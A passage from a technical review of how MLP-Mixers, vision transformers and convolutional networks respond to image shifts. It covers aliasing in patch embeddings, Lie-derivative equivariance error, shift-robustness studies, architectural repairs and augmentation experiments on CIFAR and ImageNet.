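because then **W**₂σ(**W**₁**SX**) = **W**₂**Q**σ(**W**₁**X**) = **SW**₂σ(**W**₁**X**). In other words, a hidden unit that responds to blue in the third column of patches needs a partner that responds to blue in the fourth, and so on around the grid. Nothing in the design or in the random starting weights supplies these partners, so any that exist come from training.

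Some token-mixing units tolerate a one-patch shift even without a paired unit. Tolstikhin and colleagues plotted the hidden units in the first three token-mixing layers of a Mixer-B/16 and found a range of spatial frequencies and pairs of units with opposite phase. If a unit's weights vary slowly across the grid, neighbouring patches have nearly the same weight, so a one-patch shift hardly changes the unit's input. If the weights alternate from patch to patch, the same shift can reverse the input's sign.

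Real photographs also don't wrap around at the edges. When a photograph divided into a 14 × 14 grid of patches shifts sideways by one patch, one column of 14 patches leaves the frame and another enters, so 7% of the tokens are new even for a network with circulant mixing.

Shifting an image one pixel to the right replaces only 16 of the 256 pixels in each patch with pixels from the patch on its left. But the other 240 pixels each move one place within the patch, so the embedding matrix multiplies them by different weights. Suppose patches are four pixels long and the picture is a row of fine stripes, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. An embedding with the weights (1, −1, 1, −1) gives every patch the value 2. After a shift of one pixel, each patch becomes 0, 1, 0, 1 and gets the value −2. The average over all patches also goes from 2 to −2, so the averaging at the end of the network doesn't remove the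 change. An embedding with the weights (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 2 both times, because it ignores the fine detail.

Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant*, prove this in general for one-dimensional signals. With patches of length L, a signal has L token tables, one for each shift from 0 to L − 1 pixels. A shift of L pixels gives the first table again, moved by one token. An image with 16-pixel patches therefore has 16 × 16 = 256 tables, and only one shift in 256 preserves the contents of the patches.

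Vision transformers use the same patch embedding and have the same problem. *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Soselia et al., 2023) identifies the patch embedding and the position embeddings as the only parts of a plain vision transformer that break shift equivariance.

### Aliasing

The patch embedding is a convolution with 16-pixel filters and a stride of 16, meaning it keeps only every 16th result. Any stride above one samples the picture more coarsely. According to the sampling theorem, a grid of samples can represent a repeating pattern only if it has at least two samples per cycle. A finer pattern appears on the grid as a coarser one that is not in the picture, an effect called aliasing. On a grid 14 tokens wide, for instance, a pattern with 10 cycles across the picture looks the same as one with 4 cycles, and when the picture shifts right, the false pattern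 shifts left.

Convolutional networks also sample, but in smaller steps. ResNet-50 halves its resolution five times, from 224 positions across to 7. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) explain why this sampling destroys the invariance that averaging should provide. If a unit responds only when an object part is exactly at the centre of its filter, a stride of two records the part on even pixels and misses it on odd ones, so the average depends on the part's position. In InceptionResNetV2, whose steps multiply to 60, they expect exact invariance for only one shift in 60² = 3,600.

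The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur before sampling, which works as long as every later step is linear. Azulay and Weiss give a small example in which it fails. They move a single pulse by one position, blur it with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, and keep every second value. They then set everything below 5 to zero, as a ReLU (the nonlinear function in ResNets) can do.

| Step | Pulse in fourth place | Pulse in third place |
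|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
| Blurred | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 |
| Every second value | 0 4 4 0 (sum 8) | 1 6 1 0 (sum 8) |
| After the threshold | 0 0 0 0 (sum 0) | 0 6 0 0 (sum 6) |

Blurring makes the sums equal, but the threshold makes them unequal again. Whether this happens in a real network depends on its learned weights, so blurring can't guarantee invariance.

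Nonlinear functions also cause aliasing without any stride, though it matters only for shifts by a fraction of a grid step. Squaring a wave with 5 cycles across the image produces a constant plus a wave with 10 cycles, which a grid 14 tokens wide cannot represent. GELU and ReLU also create higher frequencies. A Mixer applies GELU twice in each of its twelve layers, on a grid only 14 tokens wide.

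Azulay and Weiss shifted 1,000 ImageNet images by one pixel and ran them through six pretrained convolutional networks. With ordinary crops, ResNet-50's top class changed for 6% of images with PyTorch's pretrained weights and 14% with Keras's. When they shrank the images and placed them on a black background, the figures rose to 20% and 29%. Predictions rarely changed for images that closely resembled training images but changed up to 30% of the time for unusual ones, which suggests that the networks had learned their invariance from the training data instead of getting it from convolution. A small network without strides, feasible only on the 32-pixel images of CIFAR-10, was exactly invariant and about as accurate as its counterpart with strides (around 80%).

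### The Lie derivative and local equivariance error

Shifting by whole pixels misses part of the aliasing, and the result depends on the size of the shift. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, avoid both problems by measuring what happens as the shift approaches zero. Let T_t slide an image by a fraction t of its width, with interpolation between pixels. If a layer f is equivariant, then sliding the input, applying f and sliding the output back gives the same result as applying f directly. The Lie derivative is the rate at which the two results separate:

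$$\mathcal{L}f(x) = \frac{d}{dt}\Big|_{t=0} T_{-t}\, f(T_t\, x)$$

For a whole classifier there is nothing to slide back, because the class probabilities should simply stay the same. If sliding the picture by a thousandth of its width lowers the probability of one class from 0.800 to 0.798, the corresponding entry of the Lie derivative is about −2. The local equivariance error (LEE) squares these entries and averages them over outputs and images:

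$$\mathrm{LEE}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \|\mathcal{L}f(x)\|^2 / \dim(\text{output})$$

If the Lie derivative is zero for every image and direction, the network is equivariant to shifts of any size. In practice it is never exactly zero, and a small value gives little information about how the network responds to large shifts.

The Lie derivative also obeys a chain rule. For a network with layers f₁ to f_N,

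$$\mathcal{L}(\mathrm{NN}) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} df_{N:i+1}\,\mathcal{L}f_i$$

where df_{N:i+1}, the Jacobian of the later layers, describes how strongly they amplify or shrink a small change in the output of layer i. If a layer makes an error of 0.1 and the later layers triple it, the layer contributes 0.3 to the final error. Contributions can also cancel, so the sum of their sizes may exceed the size of the total.

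Gruver and colleagues used this to attribute the error of pretrained models to their layers. They report using 100 ImageNet test images in the main text, but the appendix gives 20 for the layer-by-layer plots. In convolutional networks, much of the error came from downsampling and nonlinearities. In vision transformers and Mixers, the patch embedding contributed the most, and the other nonlinear layers (LayerNorm, the MLPs and, in transformers, self-attention) contributed the rest evenly. ResNet-50 had nearly the same breakdown for rotation and scaling as for shifts, although convolution is equivariant only to shifts. Aliasing is the most likely common cause.

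They also derived how much error aliasing adds. In one dimension, if a signal contains the frequency n with strength H_n, then for a slide at speed v

$$\|\mathcal{L}_v\|^2 = (2\pi)^2 \sum_n H_n^2\, v^2\, (\mathrm{Alias}(n) - n)^2$$

where Alias(n) is the frequency at which the pattern appears on the coarser grid. A pattern with 6 cycles across the picture fits on a grid of 14 tokens and adds nothing. One with 10 cycles appears at −4 and adds a term proportional to 14² = 196, and one with 60 cycles appears at 4 and adds a term proportional to 56² = 3,136. The patch embedding goes from 224 positions to 14 in a single step, so there are many such patterns for it to alias. Its error does not depend on whether attention or an MLP mixes the tokens afterwards.

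### Equivariance of 410 pretrained models

Gruver and colleagues then computed the LEE of 410 pretrained ImageNet classifiers, including convolutional networks, vision transformers, and MLP-based models such as Mixers, ResMLPs and gMLPs. More accurate models had much lower translation error. Among models with the same accuracy, there was no significant difference between convolutional networks and the vision transformers and Mixers. When accuracy was not controlled for, vision transformers and Mixers were often more translation equivariant than convolutional networks. The same trends appeared for rotation and shearing, and in two tests with larger shifts, which measured the share of predictions that changed after a 10-pixel shift and the average change in output over shifts of up to 5 pixels.

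This is the widest comparison that includes Mixers, and it counts against the view that a network needs built-in equivariance to behave equivariantly. However, the paper shows the comparison at equal accuracy only as a scatter plot, without a regression to separate the effects of architecture, size and training data. Its evidence on size and training comes from case studies that change one thing at a time. Larger vision transformers and larger EfficientNets (a family of convolutional networks) had lower error than smaller ones, and a large ResMLP had lower error when trained on more data. The ResMLP result matters most here because its token-mixing weights are as unconstrained as a Mixer's, and it became less sensitive to shifts with no change to its architecture. Better augmentation or more training images also helped ResNeXt-50, a close relative of ResNet-50, although neither explicitly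 rewards equivariance. The paper is inconsistent about whether these training changes beat or only matched blur pooling, an architectural fix.

Differences in confidence may also explain part of the link between accuracy and LEE. LEE uses class probabilities, and the slope of a probability p with respect to its own score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. The same change in scores therefore produces a far smaller LEE when the network's prediction is very confident. More accurate models are often more confident, so some of the trend could come from the softmax and not from better features. The test that counts changed predictions has a similar problem, because a confident prediction is harder to overturn. Comparing models at equal accuracy removes only some of this effect, because models with the same accuracy can differ in confidence.

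Learned equivariance also weakens on unfamiliar images. Gruver and colleagues found a higher equivariance error (LEE) on ImageNet test images than on training images, and an even higher error on medical images of tissue and retinas. The gap was comparable for convolutional networks and vision transformers, which agrees with what Azulay and Weiss observed for unusual photographs. Ordinary convolutional networks showed no advantage on such images, although a strong architectural prior might have been expected to help most there.

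### Measurements inside the network

Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, reached a less favourable result for Mixers. They examined six released models: EfficientNet-B6 and B7, ResNeXt-101, Inception-V3, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer. They ran 2,000 ImageNet validation images through each, with diagonal shifts of 1 to 32 pixels. For each channel c they compared the feature map of the shifted image with the shifted feature maps of the original image and kept the best match:

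$$\text{Equivariance}(f_c, g) = \max_{c'} S\big(f(T_g X)_c,\; T_g f(X)_{c'}\big)$$

Here S is the Pearson correlation, which ignores differences in average activation. Cosine similarity is more common, but it rises with a layer's average activation, which distorts comparisons between layers. Because the measure takes the maximum over channels c′, it can still be high when a network stores a feature of the shifted image in a different channel.

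In the early and middle layers, the vision transformer and the Mixer were less translation equivariant than the convolutional networks. The scores barely changed when each channel could be matched only with itself, so the networks did not store shifted versions of a feature in separate channels. Across the six models, accuracy correlated somewhat with translation equivariance in the early and middle layers and almost perfectly with it in the final layer. Bruintjes and colleagues acknowledge that six models are a small sample, but their final-layer result agrees with Gruver and colleagues' result.

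The difference in the early layers may be partly an artefact of resolution. A convolutional network's early feature maps are fine-grained, so most shifts move them by close to a whole number of positions. If the Mixer uses 16-pixel patches, its map is 14 positions wide from the first layer on, and only two of the 32 shifts, 16 and 32 pixels, move it by a whole number of positions. The other shifts require interpolation or rounding on this coarse grid, which lowers the correlation even if token mixing introduces no error. This effect is a real property of patch-based networks, but it comes from their patches and is weak evidence of whether token mixing has learned equivariance.

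Even without this problem, a shift can affect the hidden layers and the output by different amounts. In the chain rule above, the final error contains each layer's error multiplied by the effect of the later layers. Suppose a shift changes two hidden values from (3, 1) to (1, 3) and the classifier uses only their sum. The hidden layer changes considerably, but the output stays the same. Conversely, a small error in an early layer can become large if later layers amplify it. Bruintjes and colleagues found an extreme case with rotation, where the vision transformer had low equivariance in its intermediate layers but the highest of all six models at the end. LEE at the output measures how much a shift affects the prediction, which is what a user who only wants stable labels needs. The correlation used by Bruintjes and colleagues measures whether the features move with the picture, which matters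 more for locating objects from the feature maps.

In *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) also criticise LEE for assuming that hidden feature maps move the way the input image does. They tested it on networks built to be exactly equivariant to rotation, but in which rotating the input also mixes the channels. LEE failed to detect the equivariance of any of them. Their own measure, which compares how the original and transformed activations arrange the same set of images, doesn't need this assumption. They tested rotations, not shifts, but the criticism applies to any layer-wise use of LEE.

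The assumed rule for each hidden layer affects only how the error is attributed to particular layers. The LEE of a whole classifier does not depend on it, because we know that the probabilities should not change. The sum in the chain rule does not depend on it either, since the rule for each layer cancels between that layer and the next. The comparison of 410 models is therefore better supported than the finding that the patch embedding contributes the most, although the argument from the stripes gives an independent reason to believe that finding.

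*SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026), the most recent layer-by-layer comparison that includes Mixers, uses a looser definition. It counts a layer as equivariant if some linear map turns its features for the original image into those for the transformed image, and as invariant if the features also stay aligned without such a map. The tests combined small rotations, shifts and changes of size. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, the equivariance score fell with depth from about 0.95 in the first layers, while the invariance score rose from 0.11 to 0.34. The behaviour of Mixers fell between that of convolutional networks and vision transformers.

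This definition makes it easy for token mixing to score well. If **W** is any invertible token-mixing matrix, then **WSX** = (**WSW**⁻¹)(**WX**), so a linear map from the old features to the new ones always exists, even when **W** is far from circulant. The GELU and the change in width make this inexact in a Mixer, but position-specific weights alone would not lower its score much. The correlation used by Bruintjes and colleagues would penalise a matrix that is far from circulant, so the two studies can rank a Mixer differently without contradicting each other.

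### Realistic one-pixel shifts

Many studies of shifts wrap the image around at its edges, which makes the mathematics exact but never happens with a camera. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested more realistic shifts. They resized images to 256 by 256 pixels and moved a 224-pixel crop by one pixel, so that one line of pixels left the image and another entered. They used 1,000 ImageNet images in which the object stays fully visible in every crop. They did not test any Mixers.

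They tested whether an adversary who may choose any one-pixel shift can change each network's predicted class, and whether that adversary can change the network's internal representation. To detect a change in the representation, they checked whether the shift changed which of 1,300 images of the same class was most similar. The table gives the percentage of images for which the adversary succeeded.

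| Model | Representation changes (%) | Class changes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, trained on ImageNet | 62.8 | not reported |
| ResNet-50 | 53.7 | 13.6 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 34.4 | 5.7 |
| OpenCLIP, trained on 2 billion image–text pairs | 43.0 | 14.6 |
| DINOv2, trained without labels | 37.6 | 6.6 |
| AFC, a convolutional network built for circular shifts | 10.2 | 2.7 |

OpenCLIP and DINOv2 are the "state-of-the-art models" whose representations changed for about 40% of images. The 11% that Shifman and Weiss report for networks built to withstand circular shifts also refers to representations, and the predicted class of AFC changed much less often. The nearest-neighbour test is very sensitive because a tiny change in the representation can swap two of the 1,300 images if they are almost equally similar to the test image. The 40% therefore includes some shifts that would make no difference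 to most uses of the network. A random one-pixel shift also changes DINOv2's nearest neighbour less often than the worst one does, for 15% of images.

Training on billions of images did not make these networks invariant to a one-pixel shift. DINOv2's probability for the correct class rises and falls periodically as the image shifts sideways, which Shifman and Weiss attribute to its non-overlapping patches. A patch embedding should produce this pattern because the token contents repeat each time the shift reaches a full patch. Mixers use the same kind of embedding, so their outputs may well oscillate too, but there appears to be no published figure for how often a realistic one-pixel shift changes the prediction of a specific Mixer checkpoint.

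On these numbers the ImageNet-trained vision transformer is less stable than ResNet-50, at nearly the same accuracy (76.3% and 76.7%, measured in slightly different ways). *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) also describes vision transformers as more sensitive to small shifts than standard convolutional networks, but Gruver and colleagues found no such difference. The disagreement may come from the choice of models, or from comparing representations in one case and class probabilities in the other. A comparison of one transformer with one ResNet is not enough to settle the question.

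### Repairs, and whether they fit a Mixer

Blur pooling, which Richard Zhang proposed in 2019, inserts a blur before each sampling step of a convolutional network. It helps, but Azulay and Weiss still saw the top class change for about 15% of images after a one-pixel shift when the image was small and on a black background. Blur pooling has a more basic problem in a Mixer, whose patch embedding is linear, so blurring the embedding's output is equivalent to blurring the picture first. To prevent aliasing on a 14 by 14 grid of tokens, the blur would have to remove every pattern with more than 7 cycles across the picture, leaving about as much detail as a 14 by 14 pixel thumbnail. A Mixer would need nonlinear layers before the sampling step, such as a few ordinary convolutions, to preserve fine detail.

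Rojas-Gomez and colleagues' adaptive tokenisation leaves the detail intact. It tries each possible offset of the patch grid, scores the resulting tokens with a function that ignores their order, such as their total energy, and keeps the grid with the highest score. A circularly shifted image can be divided into the same sets of patches, so the method chooses the same set and the tokens differ only by a circular shift. Ding and colleagues use a similar rule and replace the position embeddings with a convolution. The small vision transformer they trained from scratch on ImageNet gave an image and its shifted copy the same class 86.6% of the time. Their changes raised this to 100%, and accuracy from 75.5% to 76.4%. Both groups tested only transformers, and their guarantees cover circular shifts.

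Adaptive tokenisation would work unchanged in front of a Mixer, but it would solve only the sub-patch problem. The tokens would still be in shifted positions, where different token-mixing weights apply. *Rethinking Token-Mixing MLP for MLP-based Vision Backbone* (2021) addresses this by making the token-mixing weights circulant and letting them differ between channels. With a separate set for each of Mixer-B/16's 768 channels, this takes 196 × 768 = 150,528 weights, as many as the model's two ordinary token-mixing matrices. The mixing then becomes a convolution that covers the whole grid and wraps around its edges, which the fast Fourier transform computes efficiently.

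Together, the two repairs would make a Mixer exactly invariant to circular shifts by whole pixels, since no other step depends on position. No published model seems to combine them. The combined model would also lose position-specific token mixing, which is part of what distinguishes a Mixer.

Other methods leave the trained network alone. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) runs a vision transformer several times with different offsets of the patch grid, realigns the outputs and averages them. It targets tasks that need a prediction for every location, and its cost grows with the number of offsets. Shifman and Weiss instead choose the crop. They score every possible crop of a picture with a fixed function, which can be as crude as a product with random numbers, and pass only the highest-scoring crop to the network. After a small shift the same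 crop usually wins, and the network receives identical pixels. For pictures n pixels wide, crops k pixels wide and shifts of up to Δ pixels, the probability that no shift changes the output is at least

$$\left(\frac{n-k+1-2\Delta}{n-k+1+2\Delta}\right)^2$$

provided the winning crop is equally likely to lie anywhere in the picture. With 140-pixel crops from 224-pixel pictures, the bound for one-pixel shifts is (83/87)², or 91%. DINOv2's representation then withstood every one-pixel shift for 95% of images, up from 62%, while its accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%.

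The proof makes no assumptions about the network, so the method should work on a released Mixer without retraining. The main obstacle is the Mixer's fixed input size of 224 pixels. Taking 224-pixel crops from the usual 256-pixel image guarantees only (31/35)², or 78%, and matching the 91% would require images 308 pixels wide. If crops can wrap around the edges, the guarantee rises to 100% for circular shifts on any network, but it does not cover shifts caused by camera movement.

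## Learning tolerance to translation from augmented training data

Gruver and colleagues found that pretrained Mixers have about the same translation error as convolutional networks of equal accuracy, although nothing in a Mixer's design makes it tolerate shifts. The tolerance must come from training, but comparisons of released checkpoints can't show which part of training produces it. *Generalization to translation shifts* (Gunasekar, 2022) avoided this problem by training a convolutional network, a transformer and an MLP-based network from scratch on the same images, with different amounts of augmentation.

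### A controlled experiment on CIFAR

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each contain 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels, in 10 and 100 classes. Gunasekar centred every image in a 48 by 48 frame, filled the border with the average colour of the training set, and enlarged the frame to 224 by 224 pixels. The networks trained on these frames for 1,600 passes through the data. For testing, Gunasekar moved the image to each of the 17 × 17 = 289 positions that fit in the frame and measured accuracy separately at each one. The largest shift is 8 pixels both horizontally and vertically, a quarter of the image's width. The image stays whole and the same size, so its position is almost the only difference from training.

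The convolutional network was ResNet-18, with 11 million weights, and the transformer was CaiT-XXS36, a deep variant of the vision transformer with 17 million. For the MLP-based network, Gunasekar tried both MLP-Mixer and ResMLP in preliminary runs and chose ResMLP-12, with 18 million weights, because it did slightly better. ResMLP is a reasonable substitute for MLP-Mixer because it also has separate token-mixing weights for every position, but a Mixer might have done a little worse.

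The basic augmentation uses random horizontal flips and random crops that shift the image by up to 4 pixels in each direction. The full pipeline adds RandAugment, random erasing and mixup, and sometimes uses CutMix instead of mixup. The table shows the median accuracy over three runs on centred CIFAR-10 test images.

| Training augmentation | ResNet-18 (%) | CaiT (%) | ResMLP-12 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
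| None | 90.9 | 77.6 | 80.0 |
| Flips and crops of up to 4 pixels | 96.1 | 87.7 | 87.7 |
| Full pipeline without translations | 96.4 | 95.1 | 91.9 |
| Full pipeline | 97.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 |

Augmentation made a larger difference on CIFAR-100, where the full pipeline raised accuracy from 67.6% to 83.0% for ResNet-18, from 43.4% to 82.5% for CaiT and from 52.8% to 78.6% for ResMLP. ResMLP beat CaiT on both datasets without augmentation but fell behind it with the full pipeline.

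Shifting the test images widened the gap between the networks. Without augmentation, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 90.9% at the centre to 81.8% at the worst position, a relative drop of about 10%. A shift of only two pixels could lower its accuracy by more than 5%. The other two architectures lost as much as 30 to 50% in the worst case. If that drop is also relative, ResMLP's accuracy would fall to between 40% and 56%.

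Flips and 4-pixel crops alone made the convolutional networks' accuracy almost independent of position. A ResNet-18 with group normalisation stayed between 95.6% and 96.0% at all 289 positions. CaiT and ResMLP also lost a much smaller share of their accuracy than before, but they started lower. With the full pipeline, accuracy was nearly constant across positions for all three, except that ResMLP's fell once the horizontal and vertical shifts totalled more than 10 to 12 pixels, out of a possible 16.

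### Which parts of the training mattered

To test whether augmentation improves tolerance to shifts simply by making the networks better classifiers, Gunasekar removed the crops and every other translation-related operation, including shears, from the full pipeline. Accuracy on centred pictures still rose from 77.6% to 95.1% for CaiT and from 80.0% to 91.9% for ResMLP, but neither became much more tolerant of shifts. So although more accurate pretrained models tend to have lower translation error, an accurate patch-based network can still depend heavily on position. The same pipeline made the convolutional networks robust on CIFAR-10, but the effect did not hold across datasets, and Gunasekar suspects it is spurious.

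Very small crops helped a surprising amount. With crops of at most one pixel, a network sees each picture at only 9 of the 289 positions, yet the convolutional networks became almost perfectly tolerant of 8-pixel shifts and recovered most of the accuracy that 4-pixel crops had given them. This is probably because Gunasekar's ResNet-18 reduces its resolution 16-fold, so convolution already handles shifts by multiples of 16 input pixels and training only has to teach tolerance to the offsets in between. CaiT and ResMLP also gained substantially from crops of one or two pixels, particularly with the rest of the full pipeline, but they continued to improve with larger crops.

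Replacing batch normalisation in ResNet-18 with group normalisation reduced the loss without augmentation from 9.0 points to 3.5. At test time, batch normalisation rescales activations with averages collected during training, which may no longer fit when the test pictures are shifted. Group normalisation computes its averages from each picture separately. Gunasekar added weight standardisation at the same time, so the gain may not be due to group normalisation alone. The result still shows that a convolutional network's sensitivity to shifts depends on more than its filters and strides.

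TinyImageNet, with 100,000 training images of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes, allowed larger shifts. Gunasekar used a border of 16 pixels and kept the 4-pixel crops, which move an image by at most 4 pixels horizontally and 4 vertically, a total of 8. Convolutional networks trained with these crops held their accuracy at every shift tested, up to a total of 32 pixels. With the full pipeline, CaiT held its accuracy up to a total of about 20 pixels and ResMLP up to about 14. Without augmentation, all the networks lost accuracy more gradually than on CIFAR, probably because objects in TinyImageNet are less often centred and the training set already contains some variation in position.

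### What a network learns from small crops

Crops of up to 4 pixels show each picture at 9 × 9 = 81 positions. A network with position-specific weights could fit these by learning, in effect, a separate cat detector for each position. Such a network would not be expected to recognise a cat at the other 208 positions. When accuracy stays high there, the network must have learned something that applies across positions, which Gunasekar calls meta-generalization. The evidence is strongest for CaiT and ResMLP, because a ResNet would already get much of this ability from convolution.

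Other explanations could account for part of the effect. ResMLP's patch embedding, channel mixing and final averaging already treat all positions alike, so random crops may only have made it rely less on token mixing and more on features of single patches, without giving the token-mixing weights any regular structure. If the network uses the usual 16-pixel patches, a 4-pixel shift of the original picture moves it by only 1.2 patches and an 8-pixel shift by 2.3, so weights that vary smoothly across the grid might extrapolate that far. In the full pipeline, shears also move parts of the picture sideways, possibly beyond the range of the crops. The plain border marks the outline of the picture, which could help a network locate it. Nobody seems to have examined the token-mixing weights of these models to test these explanations.

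The border may explain why ResMLP fails first. With 16-pixel patches and 4-pixel crops, the outermost ring of the grid, 52 of the 196 patches, contains only border colour throughout training, so the token-mixing weights for those patches never process picture content. A shift of 5 pixels or more moves part of the picture into that ring. A convolutional network applies the same filters there as elsewhere, and a transformer applies the same attention matrices, so only its position embeddings for those patches have not been trained with picture content. Shears and other distortions in the full pipeline may put some content in the ring, which would reduce the problem without removing it.

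A more recent experiment identified a possible mechanism in transformers. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer without position encodings to classify 3D shapes, each given as a set of points. They shifted the training shapes by small distances and the test shapes by larger ones. The transformer stayed accurate, while DeepSets, a network that processes each point separately before pooling, fell almost to chance. In the transformer's first block, attention for a shape and its shifted copies often concentrated on the same single point, and the attention output tended to oppose the vector it was added to. This is consistent with the block subtracting the position of a landmark point. If points lie at 2, 5 and 9, subtracting the first gives 0, 3 and 7, and the result is the same if all three points are first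 shifted by 10.

With its fixed token-mixing weights, a Mixer cannot pick out a landmark by its content. The analogy is also limited because a shift changes the coordinates of a 3D point, but in an image it changes which token holds the content. Santos-Escriche and colleagues leave images to future work. Their experiment makes it more plausible that a network without a translation prior can learn a rule that extends beyond its training range, but it doesn't show that an MLP-based image classifier does so.

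### Limits of the CIFAR experiment

Gunasekar could train many networks from scratch because the images were small, but small images also make the problem easier by giving the patch embedding much less fine detail to alias. A 48 × 48 image can contain at most 24 cycles across its width, even after enlargement, while a 224 × 224 photograph can contain 112. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether a network recognises an object in a new place, and gives less evidence about the pixel-level instability that patches cause on detailed photographs.

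Gunasekar also measures average accuracy at each position, which can hide changes in individual predictions. If a network scores 96% at two positions but misclassifies different pictures at each, its answer changes for 8% of pictures. Across 289 positions, the average could stay at 96% even if every picture were misclassified somewhere, since 25 positions with non-overlapping 4% errors would cover the whole test set. The paper uses this measure because a test of strict invariance would penalise even convolutional networks. The result does not show how accurate a network would be if an adversary picked the worst shift for each picture.

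Finally, Gunasekar relied mainly on one network from each family and did not study width or depth. ResMLP-12 was the only MLP-based model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of its token mixing from that of its size or optimiser, which differed from those of the other two networks.

### Other comparisons of architecture and augmentation

Kauderer-Abrams (2018) reached a similar conclusion earlier for convolutional networks in *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, after training five small networks on handwritten digits. The digits were either centred in a 40-pixel frame or moved by up to 10 pixels, with the number of training images held equal. Every network trained on moved digits was much less sensitive to shifts than every network trained on centred ones, even when the first had one convolution and no pooling and the second had two convolutions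 and two pooling layers. But these networks end in a fully connected layer with a separate weight for each position, so convolution had less chance to help than in a ResNet, which averages over positions.

Augmentation also changes the hidden layers. Bruintjes and colleagues trained a ResNet-44 on CIFAR-10 with one augmentation at a time. In the middle and late layers, random crops and RandAugment raised the correlation between shifted features and the features of the shifted image. Flips and CutMix had no significant effect, though CutMix lowered the correlation in the middle layers. Lin and colleagues found that training a ResNet-18 with small rotations, shifts and changes of size preserved more equivariance in its deeper layers.

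Azulay and Weiss are more sceptical about augmentation. They trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 pictures that were either shrunk and moved around a black background or enlarged and cropped. Both kinds of augmentation reduced prediction changes after one-pixel shifts, but mainly for pictures of the sizes used in training. Azulay and Weiss saw no evidence that the networks had learned translation invariance in general. This is compatible with Gunasekar's result, because Gunasekar kept the pictures at a single size and changed only the distance they were shifted. A network can extend its tolerance to new positions and still fail on new sizes. The bias in ImageNet makes this a practical problem. Azulay and Weiss marked the eyes in its photographs of Tibetan terriers and found that almost all the photographs are centred close-ups of the face, so a network can fit them while tolerating only a narrow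 range of positions and sizes.

*Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos, 2021) measured how much a convolutional network benefits from translated training images on ImageNet. ResNet-18 scored 63.5% without augmentation and 70.1% with the standard random resized crop, which cuts out a region of random size and position and scales it to 224 pixels. Shifting the training images by up to 30% of their width and height, without changing their size, gave 69.1%, which is most of the gain. A convolutional network therefore benefits from translated training images, although its design supposedly makes them redundant.

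Bouchacourt and colleagues then measured invariance inside a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. They divided the distance between the features of an image and its shifted copy by the distance between the features of two unrelated images, then subtracted the result from one. If these distances are 0.05 and 0.5, the score is 0.9. The trained transformer scored slightly higher than the trained ResNet-18. Training raised both scores, and standard augmentation added only a little more. They conclude that the data are the main source of invariance. However, the transformer also scored higher than the ResNet before any training, so part of its advantage cannot come from data. The untrained ResNet-18 was equivariant to shifts but not invariant, as expected of convolution.

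Differences between the datasets may explain why the small effect of augmentation seems to contradict Gunasekar. ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs already show objects in many positions, whereas CIFAR has 50,000 small pictures, most of them tightly framed around the object.

For the synthetic test set *SI-Score*, Yung, Romijnders and colleagues (2021) cut 614 objects out of photographs and pasted them onto plain backgrounds, placing each at 441 positions without changing the rest of the picture. They report accuracy at each position as a percentage of the model's best, so a more accurate model gains no automatic advantage. They compared vision transformers with ResNets that had the same pre-training data and similar ImageNet accuracy. The transformers did much better when the object was near the edge, and slightly better at most other positions outside the centre. One possible reason is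 that the ResNets, unlike vision transformers, surround the picture with zeros before each convolution. As in Gunasekar's experiment, a ResNet-50 with group normalisation was less sensitive to position than one with batch normalisation.

Yung and colleagues also tested positions only 4 pixels apart to look for traces of the patch grid, and found none. This is compatible with the periodic changes that Shifman and Weiss saw in DINOv2's predictions for single images. Objects differ in shape and size, so their edges cross the patch grid at different offsets, and averaging over many objects can cancel a pattern that is strong for each one. Neither SI-Score nor Bouchacourt and colleagues tested a Mixer.

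### Why small-scale training and pretrained checkpoints rank the architectures differently

In Gunasekar's experiment without augmentation, the convolutional network is far ahead. Among pretrained models, patch-based networks do as well as convolutional ones or better, both in SI-Score and in Gruver and colleagues' comparison. These settings differ mainly in how much object position varies in the training data. An architecture's prior determines what a network does at positions the training data don't cover. With 50,000 centred pictures, ResMLP's weights for the outer patches have almost nothing to learn from, while a convolutional filter learned at the centre works everywhere.

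ImageNet models, by contrast, usually train on random resized crops, which can select as little as 8% of a photograph's area and enlarge it to the full frame, so the same object appears at many positions and sizes. This pushes position-specific weights towards a solution that works at all positions, and the architecture's built-in prior matters less. Convolutional networks benefit from varied training data too. *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that ResNets became less sensitive to an object's location as their pre-training set grew, and that accuracy improved most in the outer parts of the picture.

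This explains why the gap closes, but not why it sometimes reverses. In Gunasekar's results, the full pipeline reduces ResMLP's deficit on centred pictures from 10.9 points to 1.7, but ResMLP never overtakes the ResNet. Convolutional networks may still depend on position because of features such as strides and zero padding, whose effects more data do not easily remove. The pretrained patch-based models may also have had stronger augmentation or more data. The measurements differ too, since LEE measures the effect of an infinitesimal shift of an ordinary photograph, well inside the range that training covers, whereas Gunasekar's largest shifts lie outside it.

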